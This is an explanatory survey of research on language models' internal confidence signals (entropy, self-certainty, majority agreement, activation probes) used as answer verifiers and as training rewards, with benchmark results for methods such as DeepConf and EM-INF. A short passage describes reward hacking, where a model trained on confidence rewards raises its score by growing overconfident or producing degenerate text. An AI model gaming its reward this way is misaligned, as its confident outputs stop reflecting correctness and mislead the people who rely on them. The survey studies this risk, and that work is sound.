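# Model confidence as verifier and reward, and what happens when it is optimised

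## What are internal confidence signals, and how do they become verifiers and rewards?

An internal confidence signal is a number that researchers compute from a language model's own probabilities, sampled answers or activations (the values inside the network as it runs) and use as a measure of how sure the model is of what it has written. The data comes with every response, and most of these signals need no answer key. Some researchers use the signal as a verifier, which scores candidate answers so that a system can keep the better ones. Others use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Both uses assume that a model is right more often when it is more sure.

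### From next-token probabilities to a score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. A sampling routine randomly draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers, and a verifier can choose among them.

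Here, pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t, yₜ is the token sampled at that step, T is the response length in tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. Logarithms are natural.

The most direct signal is the probability of the response itself, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A product shrinks as the text grows. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003 and two hundred give less than a billionth, although the model was equally sure throughout. Researchers therefore take the logarithm and divide by the length:

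length-normalised log-probability = (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

Both texts now score log 0.9, or −0.11, and a score closer to zero means more certainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) treats the same quantity without the logarithm as the natural extension of a classifier's confidence to generated text. The log score is called trajectory-level entropy when it is used as a training reward. The name is confusing because the log-probability of one response is not an entropy. To get an entropy, you have to average the sum of token log-probabilities over many responses, without dividing by length, and reverse the sign. An earlier version of the reward used that plain sum, and *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added the division by length.

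Token-level entropy takes in the whole distribution at each step, including the tokens that the routine did not draw:

H(pₜ) = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v), averaged over the T steps

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, so lower entropy means the model is more certain. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) averages this entropy over the tokens in a response and uses the negative of the average as a reward.

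Self-certainty comes from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It measures how far the next-token distribution lies from the uniform distribution U, in which every token is equally likely. The distance is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V · pₜ(v))

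Higher self-certainty means the distribution is more certain. Entropy and self-certainty can differ on which of two distributions is more certain, even with a vocabulary of only four tokens.

| Distribution | Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 for each token | 1.39 | 0 |
| B | 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |
| C | 0.9, and about 0.033 for each of the other three | 0.43 | 1.19 |

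C is more certain than B by entropy, but B scores twice as high as C on self-certainty, even though B is split evenly between two likely tokens and C has a clear favourite. The measures disagree because they weight tokens differently. Entropy multiplies each log-probability by the token's own probability, so a token at 0.001 hardly counts. Self-certainty gives every token the same weight, 1/V, so unlikely tokens, whose log-probabilities are large negative numbers, can raise the score a lot. In B the two likely tokens together contribute −0.35 to the score and the two unlikely ones contribute +2.76. Cutting the unlikely ones to 0.0001 each raises self-certainty from 2.42 to 3.57 and barely changes entropy, from 0.71 to 0.70, although the two likely tokens are still equally likely.

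*PRISM* (2026) describes the same difference in terms of the direction of a KL divergence, which can change value when its two arguments are swapped. Self-certainty is KL(U ‖ p). Entropy is tied to the reverse direction, KL(p ‖ U), which equals log V − H(p), so minimising entropy maximises that divergence.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, nearly all of them implausible at any given position, so self-certainty largely measures how close to zero their probabilities are. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averages the negative log-probability of only the twenty most probable tokens, but nineteen of the twenty terms still come from tokens other than the most probable one. Self-certainty can still be a useful signal. Kang, Zhao and Song chose it because it separated right from wrong answers better than the other measures they tried,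 and Zhou and colleagues found that it beat entropy in three of five models. But the formula doesn't explain why the unlikely tokens should carry information about correctness. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer may differ from model to model.

### Signals from several answers, and from inside the network

Majority agreement needs no token probabilities. A system samples n responses to one question, extracts the final answer from each, and computes the share that give the most common one. If five of eight responses end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, the agreement is 5/8, or 0.625. This takes more compute than the token-level signals because it requires several full responses, and it works only when there is a way to tell whether two answers are the same. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that mathematics suits the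 method for this reason. Many general tasks have no rule for deciding which responses count as the same answer.

A probe reads the activations. It is a small classifier, in the simplest case a weighted sum, as in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026):

P(correct) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and position, w and b are learned in training, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A probe needs no labels when it is used, but fitting w and b requires answers already marked right or wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut the long reasoning traces of several models into chunks, each ending in an intermediate answer, and used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to compare those answers with the true ones. They then trained a small network on the last layer's activations at the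 end of each chunk. In many cases their search over probe sizes selected a purely linear probe, which suggests that the information is fairly easy to read from the activations.

A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". Such a statement is part of the output, so it does not count as an internal signal here, and it can differ from the internal signals. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a linear probe was far better calibrated than the models' stated confidence on four sets of factual questions.

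### Calibration and discrimination

A signal is calibrated if about 70% of the answers given a confidence of 0.7 are right, and likewise for every other value. Discrimination is high when right answers tend to score above wrong ones, whatever the scores are. Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

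Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. A signal that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. A signal that gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated because it gives 95% confidence to three wrong answers.

The usual measure of that failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. With one bin for each confidence value, the constant signal has an ECE of 0 and the sharp one an ECE of 0.29. It is harder for a constant signal to get a good Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome. The constant signal scores 0.21 and the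 sharp one 0.27, where 0 is perfect.

The same split appears in real probes. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on logic puzzles and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It ranked answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME itself, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80, but its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.10.

Choosing the best of several answers uses only the order of their scores, so it can tolerate bad calibration, but deciding whether to act on a single answer requires knowing what error rate goes with its score. Most of the signals above, such as a self-certainty of 2.42, are not probabilities of being correct, so their calibration cannot be checked directly. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn against reading either log-probability or entropy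 as the chance of being right without further calibration. Majority agreement lies between 0 and 1, but it moves in coarse steps that depend on the number of samples, which is one reason *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates it by AUROC.

### Score and keep, or score and update

Whether a confidence signal serves as a verifier or a reward, the system first samples a group of responses to a question and scores each one. In best-of-n selection, which uses the signal as a verifier, the system then returns the highest-scoring response and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards to update the weights, so the same signal next scores responses from a slightly different model.

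Most of the work on confidence rewards makes that conversion with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each response with the others in its group. If response i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the response gets this advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens in that context, a negative one lowers it, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. The group mean serves as a baseline. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a baseline reduces the noise in the update without biasing its direction. The older algorithm PPO estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, whereas GRPO needs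 no such network.

The source of the rewards is a separate choice. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program checks whether a response is correct, for instance by matching the final answer to a known solution. A correct response receives a fixed reward and any other response receives zero. In reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF), a term from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* by Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), the reward is a signal from the model itself. Their method, Intuitor, replaces the verified reward in GRPO with self-certainty and changes nothing else.

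Changing the reward can reverse the direction of the update, even with the same samples and algorithm, as the eight responses from before show. Suppose the correct answer is 15. Under RLVR, the two responses that end in 15 get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. If the reward is instead agreement with the majority, the five responses that end in 12 get an advantage of +0.77, and the other three, including both correct ones, get −1.29. The update then pushes the model towards 12 instead of 15. If the correct answer were 12, the two rewards would be identical.

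Under the advantage formula, doubling every score in a group or adding ten to each leaves the advantages unchanged, so GRPO depends only on how the scores of responses to the same question compare, not on whether those scores are calibrated. When every response in a group is wrong, RLVR gives them all zero reward and reinforces none of them. A continuous signal such as self-certainty, however, almost always differs slightly between responses. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences to a standard deviation of one, however small they were, so some wrong response gets reinforced.

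GRPO also carries a brake. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a reference copy, usually the model from before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term grows as the model's output distribution drifts away from the reference. *DeepSeekMath* describes such a penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of a learned reward model, and sets β to 0.04. Zhao and colleagues used 0.005 for their main runs with self-certainty, and *No Free Lunch* used the same value, an eighth as strong. The penalty discourages large changes of every kind. It contains no information about which changes are improvements.

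### Why do without labels?

RLVR has worked well in mathematics and programming, where checking is easy once the answer or the tests exist. But each new mathematics problem needs a trustworthy solution, and each programming task needs a test suite and a place to run it. Yang and colleagues add that such targets are expensive to produce in expert domains, and that open-ended work poses a deeper problem, because several different responses may be good and no single reference covers them. Learned reward models, which imitate human judgments, can be applied to more tasks. However, they often need as many parameters as the model they judge, as Kang and colleagues observe, and they become unreliable on material unlike their training data.

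Reliable answers also become harder to obtain at any price, He and colleagues argue, as models match or pass human experts in a field. A confidence signal avoids these problems because it is available for any prompt in any subject, and the token-level versions add almost no computation to generating the text. If the signal tracked correctness well enough, models could be trained on any question without anyone marking the answers.

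A confidence signal includes no evidence from outside the model. When the model is confidently wrong, a program that compares its answer with the correct one returns zero, but a confidence signal returns a high score. This error does limited damage when the signal is used as a verifier, because the signal only chooses among responses the model has already produced and doesn't change the model. Using the signal as a reward makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

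Optimisation can also lead to reward hacking, where a model earns more reward by exploiting weaknesses in the reward function rather than by doing better work. Confidence rewards are open to an unusually direct form of this because they are computed from the trained model's own probabilities, so the model can score higher simply by becoming more confident. The central questions about using these rewards are whether accuracy rises with the score or gives way to overconfidence or degenerate text, and whether a confidence signal can still be used to detect errors after training has pushed it upwards.

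## Can confidence pick the best answer or steer a search?

The simplest use of a confidence signal as a verifier is best-of-n selection. Researchers also use confidence to weight votes between answers, stop weak attempts early, and choose each step of a solution as the model writes it. The baseline for comparison is majority voting, which returns the most common answer and also needs no labels.

### Returning the most confident answer

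Kang and colleagues ran most of their selection experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled 64 responses to each question, discarded any from which a program could not extract an answer, and selected the remaining response with the highest self-certainty. They repeated the selection on only the first 4, 8, 16 or 32 responses to see how much a larger sample helped.

On LiveBench-Math, a set of problems released after the model, accuracy kept rising up to n = 64 only with self-certainty. With entropy, log-probability and the other measures, it levelled off or fell after n = 16. Response length may explain the difference. Longer responses scored higher on every measure except self-certainty. Responses that never reached an answer also scored higher on log-probability. They had often failed to reach one because the model began to repeat itself, and repeated text is easy to predict, so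 its tokens have high probabilities.

Picking the response with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than taking a majority vote. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the most confident of eight responses was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the majority answer and 49.1% for a single response. With 64 responses, the most confident was right 56.7% of the time and the majority answer 63.4%. Going from eight to 64 responses therefore improved confidence-based selection by only 2.1 points, while the vote gained 4.8.

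Self-certainty did worse in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025), which tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition problems. When the model was prompted to skip its usual long deliberation, choosing the response with the highest self-certainty gave the right answer on 6 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, while choosing the majority answer gave 14. When the model could deliberate, within a limit of 3,500 tokens, the gap shrank to 12 against 13. Across six such comparisons on three competitions, the most confident response was right less often than the majority answer in five and equally often in one.

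Choosing the most confident response is more useful on open-ended work such as programming, where voting does not apply. In Kang and colleagues' tests on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, with both Llama-3.1-8B and a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Another method, in which the model reads all the responses and picks the most consistent one, beat greedy decoding only with the larger model. Ma and colleagues also fell back on the single most confident response for code. Their approach did less well on code than in mathematics, and they suspected that the selection method was the cause.

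Kang and colleagues proposed self-certainty as a less compute-intensive substitute for a reward model, but did not compare it with one in their experiments. Self-certainty alone did not beat majority voting, whereas well-trained reward models did in earlier work they cite. All these methods miss many correct answers among the samples. In Ma and colleagues' runs without deliberation on AIME 2024, at least one sampled response was correct for 77% of problems, but their best selection rule reached 50% accuracy.

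### Votes weighted by confidence

That best rule was a weighted vote, which Kang and colleagues had adapted from the Borda count, an election method based on ranked preferences. It first ranks the n responses by self-certainty, with r = 1 for the most confident. Each response then casts

v(r) = (n − r + 1)ᵖ

votes for its final answer, and the answer with the most votes wins. The exponent p sets how much confidence counts. At p = 0 every response casts one vote, which is majority voting. As p grows, the top-ranked response outweighs all the others together, which brings back selection of the single most confident answer.

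Of the eight responses in the previous section, five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. If the responses ending in 15 rank first and third, the one ending in 9 ranks second, and the five ending in 12 rank last, the answer 12 wins by five votes to two at p = 0. It still wins at p = 1, by 15 to 14, but at p = 1.2 the answer 15 wins by 20.7 to 19.2. A minority answer can therefore win, but it needs several confident responses or a very large p. Because the rule uses ranks, the size of a single very high score makes no difference.

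The table shows each rule's percentage accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and in CRUXEval-O the model must give the output of short Python programs.

| Benchmark | n | One response | Most confident | Majority vote | Borda vote, p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 8 | 17.7 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
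| GSM8K | 8 | 82.1 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 82.1 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| MATH | 8 | 49.1 | 54.6 | 58.6 | 58.9 |
| MATH | 64 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| CRUXEval-O | 8 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| CRUXEval-O | 64 | 42.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 50.9 |

Confidence adds less than a point to the majority vote in every row. Most of the accuracy comes from agreement, and the confidence ranks matter mainly when the vote is close. The best exponent p on MATH rose from 0.5 with 8 responses to 1.2 with 64, and Kang and colleagues suggest 0.3 for up to 16 responses and 1.2 for 32 or more. They tuned p on the benchmark's test questions, so the small gains may be slightly overstated. The same pattern appeared in a single trial with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on mid-level MATH problems. With 64 responses, the most confident answer was right 84.1% of the time, the majority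 answer 87.6% and the Borda winner 88.1%. Ma and colleagues saw a gain of three problems out of 40 on AMC 2023 when the model skipped deliberation, and gains of one problem or none on the AIME exams.

### How hard selection pushes

Best-of-n selection changes which responses come out of the system, and the size of the change has a simple upper bound. Let u be the probability that a fresh response from the model scores below a given response. Best-of-n returns the given response only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it could have been any of the n draws. Selection therefore multiplies the response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the model's distribution to the selected one is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses:

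KL(best-of-n ‖ model) = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n among winners. The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. Ties can only reduce the divergence, so in general the formula gives an upper bound.

| n | Bound on the KL divergence | Most that selection can multiply any response's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 |
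| 512 | 5.24 | 512 |

The bound is the same for every scoring rule because the calculation uses only the order of the scores. It grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 64 to 512 responses adds about 2.1. The last column matters for safety. If a model makes a particular confident mistake once in 10,000 attempts, selecting from 512 responses can raise its frequency to at most about 5%, but repeated weight updates have no such limit.

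Within these limits, selection is still optimisation, and it exploits errors in the score. A response ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its score is too high, and drawing more responses gives more chances to find one with an inflated score. Kang and colleagues saw this when they tried another way of combining confidence with agreement. They averaged the self-certainty of the responses behind each distinct answer and chose the answer with the highest mean. On MATH, accuracy was 46.9% with 8 responses and 32.9% with 64, both below the 49.1% of a single response. An answer that appears forty times gets a mean near the middle of its range, whereas an answer that appears once keeps the score of its one response. More samples add more of these one-off answers, and eventually one of them has a very high score.

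Voting protects against this as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. It fails when the model gives the same wrong answer many times with high confidence.

### DeepConf: finding the weakest stretch

Averaging confidence over a whole response can hide a short breakdown in the reasoning. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, designed a method called DeepConf to detect such breakdowns. It defines confidence at each token as the negative average log-probability of the few most probable tokens at that position. It then averages these values over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and scores the response by its lowest window average. Suppose a response of 20,000 tokens has a confidence of 16 throughout, except for one window at 8. Its overall average is still about 15.2, but its DeepConf score is 8. Fu and colleagues noticed sharp drops in confidence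 around runs of words such as "wait" and "however", which expressed doubt about the reasoning so far.

They also tried the mean of the lowest tenth of windows, and tail confidence, which covers only the last 2,048 tokens.

In the offline version, the system finishes all its responses, keeps the most confident 10% or 90%, and takes a vote that weights each response by its confidence. Fu and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on four mathematics competitions. They also tested most of the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They generated 4,096 responses per problem, drew 512 of them for each trial, and averaged the results over 64 trials.

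The best-known result is GPT-OSS-120B's 99.9% on AIME 2025, using only the 10% of responses with the highest tail confidence. Plain majority voting reached 97.0%, so the gain is about one problem on a 30-problem exam. With the same settings, the weaker DeepSeek-8B gained more, going from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, a harder competition.

Averaged over all 23 model-benchmark pairs, majority voting scored 83.0%, and keeping only the top 10% of responses by lowest-window confidence scored 84.4%. Weighting votes by the same confidence measure without discarding any responses also scored 83.0%, so the whole improvement came from filtering.

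The filter can also lower accuracy. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, keeping the top 10% of responses, ranked by their least confident window, cut accuracy from 82.6% to 77.9%. With GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2025, keeping the top 10% by average confidence over the whole response cut it from 92.9% to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems where the model is confident in a wrong answer. Across 20 combinations of model and competition, the 10% filter on least confident windows raised accuracy in 12 and lowered it in 8. Keeping 90% was much safer, changing accuracy by −0.2 to +0.7 points, but it gained almost nothing on average.

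The online version saves tokens by cutting responses short. For each new problem, it works as follows:

1. The system completes 16 warm-up responses and records the lowest window of each.
2. It sets a threshold from those scores. The aggressive setting, DeepConf-low, uses the 90th percentile, so only about the top tenth of warm-up responses would pass. The cautious setting, DeepConf-high, uses the 10th percentile.
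3. It starts further responses and abandons each one as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
4. After each response it recounts the weighted vote, and it stops sampling when one answer holds at least 95% of the weight or the budget runs out.

Abandoning a response in step 3 loses little, because the offline filter would have discarded it anyway. The threshold adjusts to each problem and requires no labels. The table gives results for a budget of 512 responses, with savings measured against a majority vote over all 512.

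| Model and exam | Majority vote, accuracy | DeepConf-low, accuracy | Tokens saved | DeepConf-high, accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% | 97.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76.2% | 93.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 77.9% | 86.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 43.8% | 63.6% | 18.8% |

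The 84.7% token saving in Fu and colleagues' abstract is the largest in this comparison, and it comes from the online run, which reached 97.9% accuracy. The 99.9% accuracy comes from the offline version, which generates every response in full and so saves no tokens. Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 was again the worst case, with DeepConf-low losing 4.4 points of accuracy.

Much of the saving comes from the rule in step 4, which depends mostly on agreement. When Fu and colleagues switched that rule off, the saving on AIME 2024 fell from 66.8% to 29.7% for Qwen3-32B and from 77.9% to 57.4% for DeepSeek-8B. The majority-voting baseline always generates all 512 responses, even when the first twenty agree, so a vote that also stopped at 95% agreement would have been a stricter comparison.

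### Stopping when the model is already sure

DeepConf abandons a response when confidence drops. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, instead stop once confidence is high enough, assuming that further reasoning would be wasted. Their models reason in up to four rounds of at most 8,192 tokens each. After the first round, the system calculates entropy from the 20 most probable next tokens at each position and averages it over the response. If the average is at or below a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the model continues reasoning.

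The basic threshold is the mean entropy of first-round answers known to be correct. Estimating it takes five to ten worked examples, so the method needs a few labels. Qwen3-30B's correct first-round answers to AIME 2024 averaged 0.24 bits of entropy and its incorrect ones 0.45, and every answer below the threshold was correct. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, 88% of the answers below its threshold were correct.

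Sharma and Chopra report savings of 25–50% with no loss of accuracy against the full four rounds. The saving is less certain than the accuracy, partly because they give two figures for Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024 with the basic threshold, 43.3% and 24%. Their main AIME figures are also all exact thirtieths (43.3% is 13 out of 30), which suggests that they measure the share of problems stopped early rather than the share of tokens saved. If so, the true savings are smaller, because each of those problems had already used its first round.

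The method did not work on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model without the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. On GPQA, its correct answers averaged 0.242 bits of entropy and its incorrect ones 0.255, a difference well within chance. Sharma and Chopra conclude that useful entropy signals emerge from advanced post-training, but one model is weak evidence for that. In all three of their reasoning models, entropy also separated correct from incorrect answers less well on GPQA than on AIME 2024. Kang and colleagues had found usable confidence signals in a smaller Llama model of the same general kind, though they used self-certainty and tested it on mathematics. The choice of signal and subject may matter as much as the training.

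### Choosing each step by confidence

Selection can also happen before a solution is complete. Beam search extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps the best few after each step. *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (2023) applies it to reasoning and uses the model's own evaluation of each step as the score. This is meant to catch an error before later steps build on it. The method also adds a controlled amount of randomness to keep the remaining solutions from becoming too similar.

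Ghasemabadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Gut*, replaced the separate evaluation with numbers the model already produces. They score a candidate step by its length-normalised log-probability plus a weight times its novelty, which is the share of its tokens that are new to the current reasoning. The search divides its budget among independent trees. With 32 paths and a width of two, it grows 16 trees, keeps the best-scoring step at each point in each tree, then takes a confidence-weighted vote over the answers.

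The usual guide for such a search is a process reward model, a separate network trained to judge individual steps. Ghasemabadi and colleagues compared confidence and novelty with two process reward models on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, using 32 paths. On AMC 2023, confidence and novelty reached 65.0%, while the reward models reached 60.0% and 61.7%. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the reward models did slightly better, with 81.1% and 80.7% against 80.0%. Accuracy was about equal, since the AMC lead amounts to one or two problems out of 40. The search took 0.2 minutes per question and 5 GB of memory with confidence, against at least 1.5 minutes and 23 GB with a reward model.

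Their main results on reasoning models depend partly on labelled answers. Before the search, they fine-tuned the models on 817 mathematics problems with known answers, using a reward that rose slightly with confidence on correct answers and fell ten times as steeply on wrong ones. On AIME 2024, the search with the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model then scored 58.9% with 32 paths, against 52.2% for majority voting. It scored 54.5% without the fine-tuning, and 54.0% with fine-tuning that left out the penalty for confident errors. So about two-thirds of the lead over voting came from training on labelled answers. With the 7-billion-parameter model, also with 32 paths, the search scored 71.7%, slightly below the 72.2% for voting.

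Ghasemabadi and colleagues found that widening each tree lowered accuracy. With the number of paths fixed at 32, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 58.9% at a width of two to 47.0% at four and 44.0% at eight. They attribute the drop to lost diversity, since a width of eight leaves only four independent trees. But a larger width also means stronger selection by a fallible score at each step, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

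Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, separate the two effects better because their method follows a single path. At each step, usually a short paragraph, it samples 2, 4 or 8 continuations, keeps the one with the highest average self-certainty, and continues from it. They tested small Qwen and Llama models, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on MATH500 and on 100 problems from GSM8K. The method generally beat greedy decoding and, in several cases, equalled or beat majority voting over a similar number of samples. On a Danish translation of GSM8K, it raised accuracy up to fourfold from a low base.

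Legrand and colleagues then tested the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 MATH500 problems, with 16 candidates per step, and varied how many steps used selection by confidence. Accuracy was highest when only the first one to five steps used it, and declined when selection continued to the end. They suggest that too much selection by confidence is over-optimisation and leads to brittle or degenerate reasoning.

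When a search selects among candidates at each step, the divergence bounds for the steps add up, because each choice continues from the text that the previous one left. With 16 candidates per step, the bound is 1.84 for one step, 9.2 for five and 36.7 for twenty, compared with 5.24 for picking the best of 512 complete responses. These are upper limits, and the real shifts may be much smaller. Still, a stepwise search can move a model further from its normal output than selecting from any practical number of complete samples, and it needs only modest compute. The limit on how much selection can multiply the probability of a rare mistake also rises, from a factor of 16 after one step to 256 after two.

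Studies disagree somewhat about where in a response confidence is informative. Legrand and colleagues found higher self-certainty in correct solutions from the earliest steps, which they take as a reason to concentrate selection there. Fu and colleagues found confidence in the opening nearly useless. Keeping only the 10% of responses with the highest confidence in their first 10% of tokens lowered average accuracy from 83.0% to 81.9%. The difference in results may be due to the models. The reasoning models in the DeepConf tests write very long responses that open with restatement and exploration, while a small model answering in a few paragraphs may commit to an approach at once. Choosing a better start is also a different task from predicting, after the fact, which start led to a correct answer.

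### Lowering entropy at every token

The last method acts even earlier, before the model samples each token. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it EM-INF in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. It adjusts the logits to lower the entropy of the next-token distribution, and the model then samples as usual. It doesn't change the weights, and it needs neither several responses nor a way to compare answers.

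Lowering the sampling temperature also reduces entropy. It divides every logit by the same number, so the tokens keep their order. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, points out that optimising the logits can reorder the tokens below the top one. The gradient shows why. A small step that reduces entropy H as fast as possible changes the logit of token i in proportion to

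pᵢ · (log pᵢ + H)

The most probable token always rises, unless all tokens are equally likely. A very improbable token hardly moves, because pᵢ is close to zero, and tokens in the middle fall the most. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the changes are proportional to +0.22, −0.02, −0.11 and −0.09. The third token falls more than the fourth, so a large enough step would rank it below the fourth. The survey suggests this could help when the model is very uncertain.

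Agarwal and colleagues found EM-INF most useful on hard tasks with high uncertainty, including AIME problems, university physics and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. With EM-INF, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat three 2024 models on SciCode: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They reported that the method was three times as efficient as majority voting or repeated refinement.

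EM-INF cannot reject a bad answer. It makes the model's most probable tokens at each position even more probable, so it can help only where those tokens are usually right. Agarwal and colleagues tested entropy minimisation on predicting individual people's value judgments, a task where the model's most probable tokens are not usually right. Qwen-2.5 did poorly on this task without labelled training data, and minimising entropy did not improve its performance.

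## What does a high confidence score measure?

A response can get a high confidence score because its answer is right, the question is easy, the response is short or the wording is predictable. Best-of-n accuracy does not show which of these is responsible. Several researchers have therefore scored a fixed set of sampled responses in different ways and compared the results.

### Easy questions or right answers?

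Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets nine answers right on the easier question and one right on the harder one. Every response to the easier question has a score of 1 and every response to the harder one has a score of 0, so the score shows only which question is easier. Across both questions, there are 100 ways to pair a right response with a wrong one. The right response has the higher score in 81 pairs, the same score in 18 and the lower score in one, so the AUROC is 0.9 when ties count as half. But the AUROC for either question alone is 0.5, because all ten responses have the same score, and the score can't help choose between answers to the same question.

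Pooling responses this way is misleading with real data too. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 99% of the possible pairs of a right and a wrong response came from different questions, so a pooled AUROC mostly measures how well a score separates questions. They therefore used two separate measures, both of which are 0.5 at chance. Within-question AUROC is the probability that a right response scores higher than a wrong response to the same question. Cross-question discrimination is the probability that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often has the higher average score.

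Five reasoning models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families each generated 512 responses to every question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. The four scores compared were self-certainty over the 20 most probable tokens, negative entropy, the log-probability of the most probable token, and the logit gap (the most probable token's logit minus the twentieth's). The table averages the results over all models and benchmarks. The last column leaves out questions that a model always or never answered correctly.

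| Score | Within-question | Cross-question | Cross-question, mixed results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.666 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.661 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 | 0.608 |
| Top-token log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 | 0.606 |

Discrimination was higher across questions than within them in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and score, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34. Part of the difference comes from questions the model always or never gets right. These are easier to tell apart, and they count only in the cross-question comparison because none has both right and wrong answers. Excluding them reduces the difference for self-certainty from 0.119 to 0.046, with an interval that includes zero.

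The two measures also differ in noise, because cross-question discrimination uses the mean of up to 512 scores while within-question AUROC compares single responses. Zhou and colleagues removed this difference by comparing single responses in both cases. With the logit gap, the correct response scored higher 80% of the time when the two responses answered different questions and 58% when they answered the same one. This comparison again includes the questions that a model always or never answered correctly.

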